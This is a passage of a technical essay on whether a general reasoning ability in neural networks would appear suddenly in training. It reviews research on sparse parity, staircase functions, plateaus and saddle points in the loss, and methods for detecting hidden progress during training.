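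This view accepts most of what Soares and Ruthenis expect to see from outside, and disputes only the claim that nothing inside the system would give a warning. Yudkowsky also grants that every process is continuous "on some level", but he thinks people will recognize the relevant quantity only afterwards. Alexander illustrates the worry with an imaginary AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, while nobody knows what to measure. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, a minor journal reports an improvement on some test, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely.

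Yudkowsky's own example of the Chicago reactor is less discouraging. Enrico Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers of graphite and uranium, and they could estimate in advance when the reactor would become critical because they had a theory that identified what to count. Hidden progress in a neural network is useful as a warning only if researchers have a similar theory of what to measure.

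Ruthenis's example of someone learning a forgotten game suggests a way to compare these predictions. Researchers could invent new games, explain the rules to successive versions of a model, and have each version play against an opponent that moves at random. If Ruthenis is right, the model will play no better than chance and then, over a short stretch of training, start winning at nearly every new game. Christiano would expect some earlier system to win a little more often than chance, perhaps slowly and at great expense. On the ensemble view, the model would first win at games that resemble ones it knows, and its scores on different games would rise at different times. The hidden-progress view predicts the same flat scores and sudden rise as Ruthenis's, so researchers could distinguish the two only by looking inside the model for a planner that was already growing.

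Christiano looked for a similar sign when he asked Yudkowsky whether graphs of loss against model size would look unusual when models reached the core. Yudkowsky asked whether the transformer, the design behind modern language models, had made those graphs jump, and Christiano said it had not really. Yudkowsky thought the core might at first do nothing remarkable on existing tests, but improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring. If so, smooth results on popular benchmarks would be weak evidence against him.

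### Where the two camps part

The disagreement comes down to these points:

1. Whether a half-learned short rule gives training anything to build on.
2. Whether a network is learning anything during a plateau, a stretch of training in which the loss hardly moves.
3. Whether training can build one part of a circuit before the other parts exist.
4. Whether a network that generalizes late has just found the general solution or has been assembling it for a long time.
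5. Whether humans outdid other animals because of one small change or a long series of them.
6. Whether human language arose in one step.
7. Whether jumps within a training run lead to jumps between published models.
8. Whether anyone can detect an ability before it shows in behaviour.
9. Whether such a warning would leave enough time to correct misalignment.

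## Short rules that are slow to learn: sparse parity and staircase functions

Mathematicians can write down short rules and work out how long gradient descent needs to learn them, which partly settles whether a half-learned rule gives training anything to build on. Most attention has gone to two families of rules, sparse parity and staircase functions. Knowing part of a sparse parity rule doesn't improve a network's predictions, and networks usually learn the rule only after long training. Staircase functions contain easy terms that lead to the hard ones, so networks can learn them one term at a time.

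### A rule without partial credit

Suppose each input is a row of n signs, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The correct answer is the product of the signs at k fixed but secret positions, so it is +1 if an even number of those signs are −1, and −1 otherwise. Finding the secret positions from examples is the (n,k)-parity problem, and it is "sparse" when k is much smaller than n.

With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible rules, so naming one takes about 14 bits. Each example supplies at most one bit, because its answer is either +1 or −1. A learner therefore needs at least 15 examples, and with 24 there is about a 0.1% chance that any wrong rule still fits. In general, roughly k log n examples contain enough information to identify the rule.

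That information is hard to use. Suppose the secret positions are 3, 17 and 42, and a learner guesses 3, 17 and 8. If we multiply the guessed answer by the correct one, the signs at positions 3 and 17 appear twice and cancel, which leaves the product of the signs at positions 8 and 42. That product is +1 when the two answers agree, which happens on exactly half of all inputs. All 19,599 wrong rules score 50%, whether they have two positions right or none, so a learner that relies on the score can't tell when it is getting close.

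Computer scientists make this precise with the statistical-query model. A learner in this model can ask for averages over all inputs, such as how often a certain guess is right, but it can't see individual examples. Each average comes with some error, and one query can distinguish only a small share of the possible rules from the rest. Barak and colleagues explain that such a learner needs on the order of n^k queries if the error has a fixed size. For n = 50 and k = 3, n^k is 125,000. More precise averages reduce the number of queries, but the extra work needed to get that precision cancels the saving.

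Gradient descent is essentially a learner of this kind, since it updates the weights using averages over batches of data. The bound of order n^k therefore applies to it too, whatever the network's design, unless its averages are extremely precise.

Other methods can do far better. If each +1 is written as 0 and each −1 as 1, the answer depends only on whether the relevant inputs add up to an even or an odd number. Each example is then a linear equation with 50 unknowns, one for each position, which equal 1 if the position is relevant. A few more than 50 examples usually determine all the unknowns, and Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve simultaneous equations, finds them quickly. So the difficulty comes from how gradient descent uses the examples.

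This holds only if every answer in the data is correct. If a small share of the answers are wrong, the equations contradict each other and elimination fails. Researchers believe that every method then needs a number of steps that grows as n raised to a power proportional to k, and several cryptographic schemes rely on this belief.

### How networks learn parity

Barak and colleagues trained small networks on problems with 10, 20 or 30 inputs, of which 2, 3 or 4 were relevant. They tried fifteen designs, including ordinary two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 neurons, single neurons with a wave-shaped response, and networks that multiply several sums together. They combined each design with three kinds of random starting weights, three loss functions, and batches of 1 to 1,024 examples. For every combination, at least one of four learning rates (training step sizes) gave a perfect score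 on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps in at least 5 of 25 runs. Small transformers learned the rule too, but only with batches of at least 16.

In almost every design, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly to zero. Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the explanation that training was a random search for the right positions, although such a search would produce the same pattern.

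The best evidence that training is not a random search comes from a million training runs by Barak and colleagues, none of which succeeded near the start. A random search with a 1 in 19,600 chance at each step would be more likely to succeed on its first step than on any later single step. Out of a million such searches, about 50 would succeed on the first step and about 50,000 within a thousand steps.

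The time a run took also depended heavily on its random starting weights and much less on which examples it saw, whereas a random search would depend on luck throughout. Widening the network eventually stopped speeding up learning, though it should have kept helping if the extra neurons were running extra searches.

Training follows a tiny difference between the gradients on relevant and irrelevant weights, which Barak and colleagues call a Fourier gap. They illustrate it with one neuron whose weights all start at 1, so it switches on when at least half of its inputs are +1. The gradient on each weight depends on the average of the correct answer times that weight's input, over the cases where the neuron is on. The correct answer is the product of the k relevant inputs, so multiplying it by a relevant input cancels that input and leaves a product of k − 1 signs. Multiplying it by an irrelevant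 input gives a product of k + 1 signs. Shorter products correlate more strongly with the majority sign, so the relevant weights have larger gradients.

With 51 inputs and k = 2, the gradient is about 0.056 on a relevant weight and 0.0011 on an irrelevant one. Averaging about 160 examples reduces the random noise to about 0.056. With k = 4, the gradient on a relevant weight is only 0.0011, and reducing the noise that far takes about 380,000 examples. The signal is present from the first step in both cases, but detecting it with k = 4 takes about 2,400 times as many examples.

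How sudden the learning looks therefore depends on whether one counts steps or examples. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer network learns sparse parity if each batch contains on the order of n^k examples. With batches that large, the relevant positions emerge in a single step rather than after a long search. In *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems*, Kou, Gu and colleagues (2024) cut the total number of examples from roughly n^(k+1) to roughly n^(k−1). They used a variant of SGD that moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction its gradient indicates and ignores very small gradients. Training takes only on the order of k log n steps because each batch is very large. The same rule can take few or many steps to learn, but it needs a large amount of data either way.

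To study the plateau, Barak and colleagues analysed an idealized network that divides its inputs into k equal blocks, with one relevant input in each. The network takes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the k sums together. They considered gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and no sampling noise. They proved that when k is at least 3 and n is large, the network spends nearly all of its training time with an error of at least 49%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

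If all the weights start at 1, the irrelevant weights never change, while each relevant weight w grows at a rate of w^(k−1). When k is 3, w takes half a unit of time to go from 1 to 2, a quarter to go from 2 to 4, and an eighth to go from 4 to 8. The relevant weight therefore grows faster and faster from the beginning, but the other inputs in its block hide its effect until it is large.

The share of training that the network spends near chance grows with n. With three blocks of 100 inputs, the error first falls below 49% about two-thirds of the way through, so the network is measurably better than chance for the last third. With three blocks of 10,000, the error first falls below 49% after 97% of training. The network spends nearly all of its training near chance only when the problem is very large.

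Two of the fifteen network designs had no plateau. One had 100 neurons and the other 1,000, all of which raise their input to the power k, and their error fell at a steady rate from the start of training. So a network's behaviour can improve gradually even when the rule gives no partial credit.

Theorists can also calculate where a jump will occur. *A simple mean field model of feature learning* (2025) studies how error on sparse parity drops as the number of training examples increases. A basic version of its theory predicts roughly when learning starts but makes the drop too gradual. A version with one more set of parameters closely matches the drop's position and sharpness. These calculations require knowing the form of the rule in advance, and nobody knows it for general reasoning.

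### Staircase functions and the size of a leap

In 2021 Emmanuel Abbe and four colleagues introduced staircase functions, a family of rules in which partial knowledge does help. A staircase function is a sum of products in which each product is the previous one multiplied by one more input, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃. Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the signs at three unknown positions among the n inputs, and the answer is a number rather than a sign.

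A network that always answers 0 has an average squared error of 3 on this staircase. The error falls to 2 if the network learns x₁, to 1 if it also learns x₁x₂, and to 0 when it learns the whole rule. On the parity x₁x₂x₃ alone, the error stays at 1 until the network has learned something about the whole product.

Each term also narrows the search for the next. With 100 inputs, one could find x₁ by checking which input correlates with the answer, then find x₂ by multiplying x₁ by each of the other 99 and checking the products, and find x₃ the same way by multiplying x₁x₂ by each of the remaining 98. That takes at most 297 checks, while the parity of three inputs has 161,700 candidates. Gradient descent doesn't check candidates one by one, but once the weights on x₁ have grown, the gradient on x₂ carries a much clearer signal.

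*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz, 2022) identifies which rules have enough steps. A rule has the merged-staircase property if we can order its products so that each brings in at most one new input. The rule x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ has it because the single-input terms introduce all four inputs before the long product. The rule x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ lacks it because x₃x₄ brings in two new inputs at once.

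They proved that a network can learn nearly every rule with this property, and no rule without it, from a number of examples proportional to n. The exceptions are certain symmetric rules that have the property. The proof covers two-layer networks wide enough to be described by the overall distribution of their weights instead of each weight separately. Methods that only adjust the weights on a fixed set of features need on the order of n³ examples for both x₁x₂x₃ and its staircase, so the steps don't help them.

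Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extended this to rules with missing steps. The leap of a rule is the largest number of new inputs that any product adds, with the products ordered to make that number as small as possible. The staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, and x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. The rule x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ + x₂x₃x₄x₅x₆x₇ has a leap of 4, because its longest product contains four inputs that the shorter ones don't.

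They conjecture that for nearly all rules, ordinary SGD with one fresh example per step needs on the order of n^(L−1) steps if the leap L is 2 or more, and on the order of n steps if the leap is 1. Each step computes a gradient for all n inputs, so the total computation scales as n times the number of steps. The predictions for 100 inputs are as follows.

| Rule | Leap | Steps | Total computation |
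|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 2 | 100 | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃x₄ | 4 | 1,000,000 | 100,000,000 |

The law gives only growth rates, without constants or logarithmic factors, so the ratios between step counts mean more than the counts themselves. It predicts that the three-input parity takes about 100 times as many steps as its staircase, and that adding the single term x₁x₂ to a four-input parity reduces the number of steps by a factor of about 10,000.

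Mathematicians have proved only parts of this law. The 2022 paper proved, for very wide networks, that the staircase needs a number of examples proportional to n and that x₁x₂x₃ needs more. The 2023 paper proved the predicted scaling for some rules with larger leaps, but only for normally distributed inputs and a modified SGD that trains one layer at a time and keeps the weights within bounds.

For sign inputs, Abbe and colleagues proved a matching lower bound for learners that work with noisy averages, but it does not directly apply to SGD that sees one example at a time. Kou and colleagues showed that about n^(k−1) examples are enough to learn parity on sign inputs, though again with a modified method. The full law for ordinary SGD on sign inputs remains a conjecture.

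Experiments with unmodified SGD agree with it so far. Abbe and colleagues trained a network with 300 neurons on 100 inputs to learn the sum of x₁ and the products of the first 5, 9 and 14 relevant inputs. The leaps between these terms are 4, 4 and 5. The loss fell in separate drops, the first after roughly n steps, the next two on a scale of n³ steps, and the last on a scale of n⁴. During each plateau the weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero although some directions still lower the loss. In another experiment, a network with 1,000 neurons found the relevant inputs of x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ in fewer than 5,000 steps, with no plateau.

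This staircase is a counterexample to the claim that a compact algorithm must be learned suddenly. The rule is very short, gradient descent learns it, and each of its parts reduces the error separately. Networks learn it much faster than x₁x₂x₃, even though it takes slightly longer to describe, so the length of a rule is a poor guide to training time.

Leap is an imperfect guide too. *Learning sum of diverse features* (2024) describes a method that reduces the leap of some rules to at most 2 by changing the answers before training. Take the rule x³ − 3x, where x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. For such inputs the definition also counts powers of the same input, so the leap is 3, and the answer has no correlation with x or x². But the squared answer tends to be large when x is far from zero, so training on squared answers exposes the relevant input. The method can't help with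 parity, because parity's answers take only two values and changing them only substitutes two other values.

A rule with a small leap can still be hard to learn if it involves many inputs. Abbe and colleagues give the example of a rule whose simple terms reveal every relevant position, but which also contains one very long product. The network would find the positions quickly but might still struggle to compute the product. Their law assumes that the number of relevant inputs stays fixed as n grows.

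### Supplying the missing steps

Parity is slow to learn partly because of the examples researchers choose for it. Kou and colleagues mention work showing that a curriculum, in which a learner sees some kinds of examples before others, can reduce the number of examples needed so that it grows only in proportion to n. The training data must combine ordinary "dense" inputs, where the two signs are equally common, with "sparse" ones, where one sign is rare.

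Sparse inputs help because they let a learner test each input separately for relevance. Suppose each sign is −1 only 5% of the time, and three inputs are relevant. The average sign is then 0.9, and the average answer is 0.9³, or 0.73. The answer times a relevant input averages 0.81, because that input cancels and leaves a product of two. The answer times an irrelevant input averages 0.66. The learner can therefore pick out the three relevant inputs, then learn how to combine them from dense inputs.

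Here the rule stays the same, whereas a staircase adds terms to it. The same short rule can therefore be among the slowest to learn or fairly quick to learn, depending on the examples. Barak and colleagues recount that Daniely and Malach reached a similar result in 2020 by choosing inputs in which the relevant signs always agree.

Revealing part of the answer also helps. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) points out that a learner who already knows one of the three relevant signs has only a two-input parity left to find. The number of examples it needs falls from roughly n² to n, or from 10,000 to 100 when n is 100. *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) extends this idea by treating parity as a special case of reasoning along a tree and using the parities of the first one, two, three and more relevant inputs as preparatory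 tasks.

Networks can also build their own intermediate results. *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026) trains a model in phases to produce extra tokens that consist of numbers instead of words. In phase k, the newest token learns to predict the parity of the first k bits. The next phase only has to combine that token with one more bit, a two-input problem however long the parity is. On parities of a hidden subset of the bits, this did substantially better than a curriculum that only arranged the data. The paper's theory covers only the parity of all the bits and assumes that each token already predicts its parity perfectly.

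In these examples, someone has to know the steps in advance, or at least divide the training into phases. *Algorithmic Separation between Constant-Depth and Logarithmic-Depth Neural Networks* (Ren, Wang and Lee, 2026) studies rules that include the steps, as a staircase does, but whose steps grow much faster. Its main example starts with products of two neighbouring inputs, such as x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, then combines these into products of four, eight and so on, until one product contains every input.

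With 1,024 inputs, this takes ten levels. A learner that tried only pairs of the newest products at each level would make about 700,000 checks in total. The number of possible products of 1,024 inputs has 309 digits, so no learner could try them all. Ren and colleagues proved that a network with about one layer per level can learn such rules efficiently. Each layer forms candidate products from what earlier layers have learned and keeps only those that appear in the rule.

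They also proved that networks with a fixed number of layers and reasonable limits on width and weights can't even approximate these rules well when n is large. A partial product therefore helps only if the network is deep enough to build on it. Unlike ordinary SGD, the training method in the proof adjusts the layers one at a time, so the result shows that a network can learn an extremely long product in steps, but not that today's training methods would do so. Training one layer at a time doesn't always work, either. Barak and colleagues found a deep network that learned parity when its layers were trained together but did no better than chance when they were trained one after another.

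### Does the material that teaches reasoning have steps?

If general reasoning resembles a staircase, gradient descent should learn it in stages that each lower the loss. If it resembles a parity, the network should show little or no improvement until it has learned most of the parts. Researchers have yet to measure where real training data fall between these two. Barak and colleagues leave open how much tasks such as language processing and writing programs involve parity-like searches. The leap is hard to measure in real text because its definition assumes independent inputs, and words depend heavily on one another.

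We have good reasons to expect many steps. People write textbooks that go from easy problems to hard ones, and they often show their working. Many tasks also have easy parts even when nobody has arranged them for a learner. When we multiply two four-digit numbers, the last digit of the result depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, while the middle digits depend on nearly all eight input digits. A network trained only on final answers could get the last digit right long before the others. A worked solution that lists the partial products breaks the work of finding the hard middle digits into short calculations.

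The uniform random signs in the parity problem are also unusually unhelpful data. In ordinary text, related words tend to occur near each other and in familiar combinations, which can reveal part of a rule, as the sparse inputs do. The 2019 experiments on how classifiers learn look more like a staircase than a parity, because a simple classifier accounted for the early progress.

Some training, however, gives credit only for a complete solution. Suppose a proof has ten steps, the model gets each one right half the time, and a checker looks only at the end result. The model succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. If it learns to get the first three steps right every time, it still succeeds only once in 128. If the developers supply the first nine steps, it succeeds half the time. Rewarding only final answers can therefore provide very little feedback on a task with several steps. The ordinary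 text that language models train on also contains small tasks of this kind. In the Pythia runs, copying a repeated list required two attention heads, and the ability appeared suddenly.

The leap law suggests that such jumps have to be small. Suppose a learner sees ten trillion examples and has 10,000 candidate inputs to choose from. Ignoring constants, it could learn a leap of 4, which takes about a trillion examples, but not a leap of 5, which takes ten thousand trillion. A core with ten parts that help only in combination would need about 10³⁶ examples, so gradient descent would not find it.

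The law concerns simple networks that start from random weights, and large language models may learn differently. But if it holds even roughly for them, people who expect the core to appear suddenly must assume that most of its parts form earlier for some other reason. Ruthenis suggested, for example, that the core might grow out of an existing planning module. Training would then resemble learning a staircase function, with only the last step left to learn when the core appears.

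That last step could still be by far the most valuable. The rule x₁ + x₁x₂ + 10x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 1, so under the law, learning should be quick for large enough n, and the network can find x₁, x₂ and x₃ in turn. A network that has learned none of the terms has an average squared error of 102. Learning x₁ and x₁x₂ reduces the error to 100, and learning the last term reduces it to 0. Small early terms also take more examples to detect, and Ren and colleagues' limit on the resources needed for learning rises as the smallest term shrinks.

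In Yudkowsky's example, the Wright brothers' prototypes were likewise real steps that brought almost none of the benefit. Someone who tracked only the network's total error would see a 2% improvement and then a sudden, large drop. Measuring how well the output matched each term separately would show the network learning x₁ and x₁x₂ first.

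## Why training loss falls in steps

When Abbe and colleagues trained a network on a sum of increasingly long products, the loss fell in drops separated by long plateaus, partly because the network had to find hidden inputs. But networks that don't have to find hidden inputs can produce the same curve, because the effects of weights in successive layers multiply. *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks* (Berthier, Montanari and Zhou, 2023) describes these plateaus as a recurring observation and notes that each drop is much shorter than the plateau before it.

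### Weights that multiply

Suppose a network's output is the product of k weights. The correct output is 1, every weight starts at 0.1, and the loss is the squared error. Because the weights start equal and play the same role, they stay equal, so the output is w^k, where w is their shared value. With five weights, the output starts at 0.00001 and the loss starts at almost exactly 1.

Raising one weight a little changes the output by that amount times the other k − 1 weights. Under gradient flow, with time measured in convenient units, each weight therefore obeys

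dw/dt = (1 − w^k) w^(k−1).

The first factor is the remaining error and the second is the product of the other weights. At the start the error is largest, but with five weights the second factor is only 0.0001, so the weights barely move.

While the output is far below 1, the first factor stays close to 1 and we can ignore it. With this approximation, the plateau lasts about 2.3 time units for k = 2, the natural logarithm of 1/0.1. For larger k it lasts about 0.1^(2−k)/(k − 2), or 10 units for k = 3, 50 for k = 4 and 333 for k = 5. Solving the full equation lets us separate the plateau from the drop that follows.

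| Number of weights | Time until the loss reaches 0.9 | Time for the loss to fall from 0.9 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 7.4 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 47.9 | 2.1 |
| 5 | 331.5 | 2.0 |

The drop takes about two units of time in every case, while the plateau before it becomes much longer. A single weight has no plateau, because the remaining gap shrinks by a fixed fraction in each unit of time.

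With five weights, each weight takes 292 units to double to 0.2. By then about 88% of the plateau has passed and the loss has fallen by less than 0.1%. The next doubling takes only 36 units. All five weights exist from the beginning and move in the right direction throughout, so the plateau isn't caused by a missing part. The relevant weights in Barak and colleagues' idealized parity network grew in the same way, but there the irrelevant inputs also helped to hide the progress.

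If we set all the weights to zero, the gradient is zero because each weight is multiplied by other weights that are zero, so training never starts. Raising all the weights together would lower the loss, but with two weights, raising one and lowering the other would increase it. Zero is therefore a saddle point, like the top of a mountain pass. Weights of 0.1 are close to this point, where the slope is gentle, so the loss falls slowly at first. Once the weights move away, the loss drops until they reach another point where the gradient is zero. If that is also a saddle point, the loss flattens again and the cycle repeats.

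The length of the plateau depends heavily on the starting weights. For k = 5, starting them at 0.2 shortens it from 333 units to 42, and starting them at 0.05 lengthens it to almost 2,700. For k = 2, halving the starting weights adds only 0.7 units.

### Strong patterns first

A network's loss can fall in several steps only if the network has several things to learn. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out how deep linear networks learn. These networks leave out the nonlinear functions between layers. Extra layers don't let such a network compute anything that one layer couldn't, but they change how it learns, because the weights of successive layers are multiplied together.

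The theory splits the relationship between inputs and correct outputs into separate patterns, each with a strength s. For example, a network learning facts about living things might learn a strong pattern that separates plants from animals and a weaker one that separates birds from fish. In a network with two layers of weights, the learned amount a of each pattern follows da/dt = 2a(s − a). This is the two-weight toy model again, with s as the target.

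Suppose there are three patterns with strengths 4, 2 and 1, and the network starts with a millionth of a unit of each. It has learned half of the first pattern at time 1.9, half of the second at 3.6 and half of the third at 6.9. The total squared error falls from 21 to 5, then to 1, then to 0, with flat stretches in between. If the network starts with a thousandth of a unit instead, it learns the same patterns in the same order, but each drop begins at about the time the previous one ends, so the flat stretches almost disappear.

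A later paper on these networks, *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018), calls this learning "quasi-stage-like". Performance on each pattern improves very slowly for much of the time, then quickly approaches its final level. A shallow linear network learns the same patterns without this delay.

The exact solution assumes that the starting weights already line up with the patterns. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (Jacot, Ged and colleagues, 2021) studies random starting weights instead and finds that their size determines how training proceeds. In very wide networks, the dividing line is a typical weight of one over the square root of the width, or about 0.03 for layers of 1,000 neurons. With larger weights, training starts close to a perfect solution and far from any saddle point, and the loss falls smoothly. With smaller weights,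 it starts close to a saddle point and far from a solution.

Jacot and colleagues conjecture that a network with very small weights visits one saddle point after another and adds a pattern each time, which they call saddle-to-saddle dynamics. They trained a four-layer network to fill in the missing entries of a 10 × 10 table built from three patterns. The loss had three plateaus, one for each saddle point that training passed. However, they proved only the first step, from the saddle point at zero to the next one. For networks with more than three layers, the proof guarantees that step only with a probability of at least one half.

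### Adding one unit at a time

Real networks aren't linear, but *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) extends the theory to networks with nonlinear functions, to the convolutional networks used for images, and to attention. In each case, the network at first behaves like a much smaller one, and its effective size then grows by one or a few units at a time. A unit is a neuron in an ordinary layer, a filter in a convolutional network, or an attention head.

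Saddle points arise here because large networks contain smaller ones. Suppose a network has ten neurons, nine with all their weights at zero and one that does as well as any single neuron can. In many designs the nine receive no gradient, because the gradient for a neuron's incoming weights is multiplied by its outgoing weights, and vice versa. The tenth receives none because it is already at its optimum. Training therefore stalls with the loss well above zero, and it typically resumes only when some of the nine drift far enough from zero to start growing.

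Zhang and colleagues find two reasons why units tend to join one by one. In linear networks, the cause is the data, because stronger patterns grow faster. In simplified linear attention layers, the cause is the random starting weights. Each head's weight v grows faster as it gets larger, at a rate of roughly v². If one head starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the first reaches 1 after 99 units of time, when the second has only reached 0.0099. A small difference in starting weights therefore decides which head learns first, and the others learn later.

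These two causes lead to different predictions, which Zhang and colleagues tested in simulations. More attention heads should shorten the plateaus, because the heads with the most favorable starting weights begin closer together when there are more heads, but more neurons should hardly affect a linear network. Making all the patterns equally strong should cause a linear network to learn them all in a single drop, but should only shorten the plateaus of an attention layer. The simulation results matched all of these predictions.

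*Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) uses the same picture to predict when the loss will drop and by how much. It divides the neurons of a two-layer network into active ones, which affect the network's output, and dormant ones, whose weights are still too small to do so. During a plateau, each dormant neuron quickly turns towards whatever best matches the remaining error and then slowly grows. The first to reach a certain size becomes active, the loss drops, and the weights of the active neurons settle at new values. This changes the remaining error, so the other dormant neurons turn and grow again until the next one becomes active.

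Their formula for the wait has the same form as the toy model's. For a neuron with a starting size of 0.1 and a constant matching error of one unit, it gives waits of 2.3, 9, 49.5 and 333 units when two, three, four and five weights are multiplied together.

Kunin and colleagues also tested the method on a small nonlinear network that learned to add numbers as on a clock face. They represented each of 20 numbers as a shifted copy of one pattern, made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in order of strength. By their formula, the first wave accounts for 76% of the starting error, the second for 19% and the third for 5%. The shortest possible wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so halving the strength makes that wait eight times longer, all else equal.

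### When the steps disappear

Nearly all of these results assume small starting weights, and they describe gradient flow, so they leave out the noise from random batches. Kunin and colleagues proved that their method matches gradient flow exactly only for one very simple kind of linear network, in the limit where the starting weights shrink to zero, and there is still no general proof.

Zhang and colleagues analysed training mathematically only in two-layer networks, although many deeper networks also learned in steps in their simulations. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (Bantzis, Simon and Jacot, 2026) gives some support for stepwise learning in deep networks. It studies a common design whose nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, and shows that the best route away from the first saddle point favours a single pattern in the deeper layers. In layer 16, the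 leading pattern is at least about twice as strong as any other.

Starting from large random weights usually removes the steps. Intermediate weights make the plateaus less pronounced, but the network still learns roughly from simple to complex. Some designs break the rule even with small weights. For example, networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function, begin by growing a single pattern, but their later training doesn't generally follow the saddle points.

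Developers usually train language models with Adam, a version of SGD that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. In the five-weight toy model without noise, Adam would raise the weights at a roughly constant speed. The loss would reach 0.9 after about half the time the weights take to rise from 0.1 to 1, instead of after 99% of it. This is a simplification, because Adam also divides by the noise in real gradients, but it suggests plateaus in real training could be much shorter than the theory predicts.

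### Smooth curves made of small steps

The loss of a language model usually falls smoothly after the earliest part of training, but the model may still be learning in steps. The total loss is an average over very many tokens, so a step that affects only a few of them is too small to see.

Suppose a skill matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 50%. The loss on those tokens falls from 4.6 to 0.69, but the average loss falls by only 0.0004. If the loss has a standard deviation of about 3 across tokens, each fresh batch would need more than 50 million tokens to reduce the random noise in the average to the size of that drop.

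*The quantization model of neural scaling* (Michaud et al., 2023) builds a general theory on this idea. It proposes that a network's knowledge comes in separate chunks, called quanta, and that the network learns the most frequently used ones first. If the frequencies follow a power law, so does the total loss, giving the smooth curve developers see when they train larger models or use more data.

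For example, suppose skills are needed with relative frequencies 1, 1/4, 1/9, and so on. Learning the first skill removes 61% of the total loss. After ten skills, 5.8% remains, and after 100, 0.6%. The eleventh skill removes half a percent of the original loss. A graph would show a few steps early on and then a smooth curve, even if the network learned every skill instantly.

The theory is hard to check token by token, because predicting one token may require several skills. If a token needs grammar, a fact and some arithmetic, its loss may fall in three small drops or in one long slope. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) tried to separate these contributions. They split each change in the weights into movements along a limited number of directions, choosing those where the loss had the highest curvature. They then estimated how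 much each movement changed the loss on every token, and grouped tokens whose estimated changes followed similar curves over training.

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested their method on a transformer with 9 million weights that learned to add three-digit numbers. The sum has up to four digits, some of which require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping the tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions, but not the digits that required a carry. No group contained more than 51% carries, whereas splitting the loss by direction produced a group with 97%. The model had apparently learned to carry at a particular time, but this didn't show in the ordinary curves because each digit also depended on other skills.

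They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia and looked at 26 directions along which the average loss fell. In 22 of them, at least one group of tokens had a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Some of these groups improved suddenly along their direction while their ordinary loss was falling smoothly.

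This is good evidence that a smooth curve can hide separate events, but weaker evidence that those events are sudden. In the addition test, Kangaslahti and colleagues found a "hidden breakthrough" in 35.5% of the groups, compared with none when they used the ordinary loss. They date a breakthrough to the point where a curve bends most sharply, and count it as hidden if that point comes after the total loss has flattened. Even a gentle curve has such a point, so the 35.5% figure reflects when the learning happened, not how abrupt it was. They also dropped the tokens that got worse along a direction, which was nearly half of them on average in the addition test.

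### Stages without visible drops

One can also look for stages by measuring the shape of the loss around the current weights. The local learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights must be set to keep the loss near its present level. The nearby settings that raise the loss by less than a small amount ε form a region. As ε shrinks, the region's volume falls roughly in proportion to ε raised to some power, and that power is the coefficient.

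For one weight with the loss w², the region where the loss is below ε runs from −√ε to √ε. Its length is proportional to ε^(1/2), and the coefficient is the exponent, 1/2. With the flatter loss w⁴, the coefficient is 1/4. Two weights with the loss u² + v² have a coefficient of 1, since both must be close to zero. But if the loss is (1 − uv)², many pairs of weights give zero loss, such as 1 and 1 or 2 and 0.5. Only movement away from this curve of solutions raises the loss, so the coefficient is again 1/2. A higher coefficient means the network relies on more finely tuned weights, which usually indicates a more complex solution. Researchers estimate it for real networks by letting the weights wander randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rises.

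Hoogland and colleagues tracked this coefficient through training in *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning* (2024). They marked a new stage wherever the coefficient's curve levelled off, then checked what the model had learned during each stage. A small language model with two layers of attention heads first learned which tokens tend to follow which, then common longer phrases. It then developed previous-token heads, followed by the heads that continue a repeated sequence. Little new appeared in the last stage. They also trained small transformers to infer a numerical rule from examples in the input. These first learned to make the best guess possible without using the examples, and only later learned to use them.

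The stages follow a sensible order, with simple statistics learned before the circuit that needs two parts working together. But the coefficient is a single number for the whole network, so if a large model learned thousands of things at once, their separate effects on it could blur into a smooth curve, as they can in the total loss.

### One large step or many small ones

Suppose first that the general core is learned in one large step, as in the five-weight toy model. If the plateau fills a 100-day training run, the weights reach 0.2 on day 88 and 0.4 on about day 98, and the loss drops over roughly 14 hours. Someone watching only the loss would have hardly any warning, but someone who knew which weights to measure could predict the date of the drop, because in this model the size of those weights determines the remaining time.

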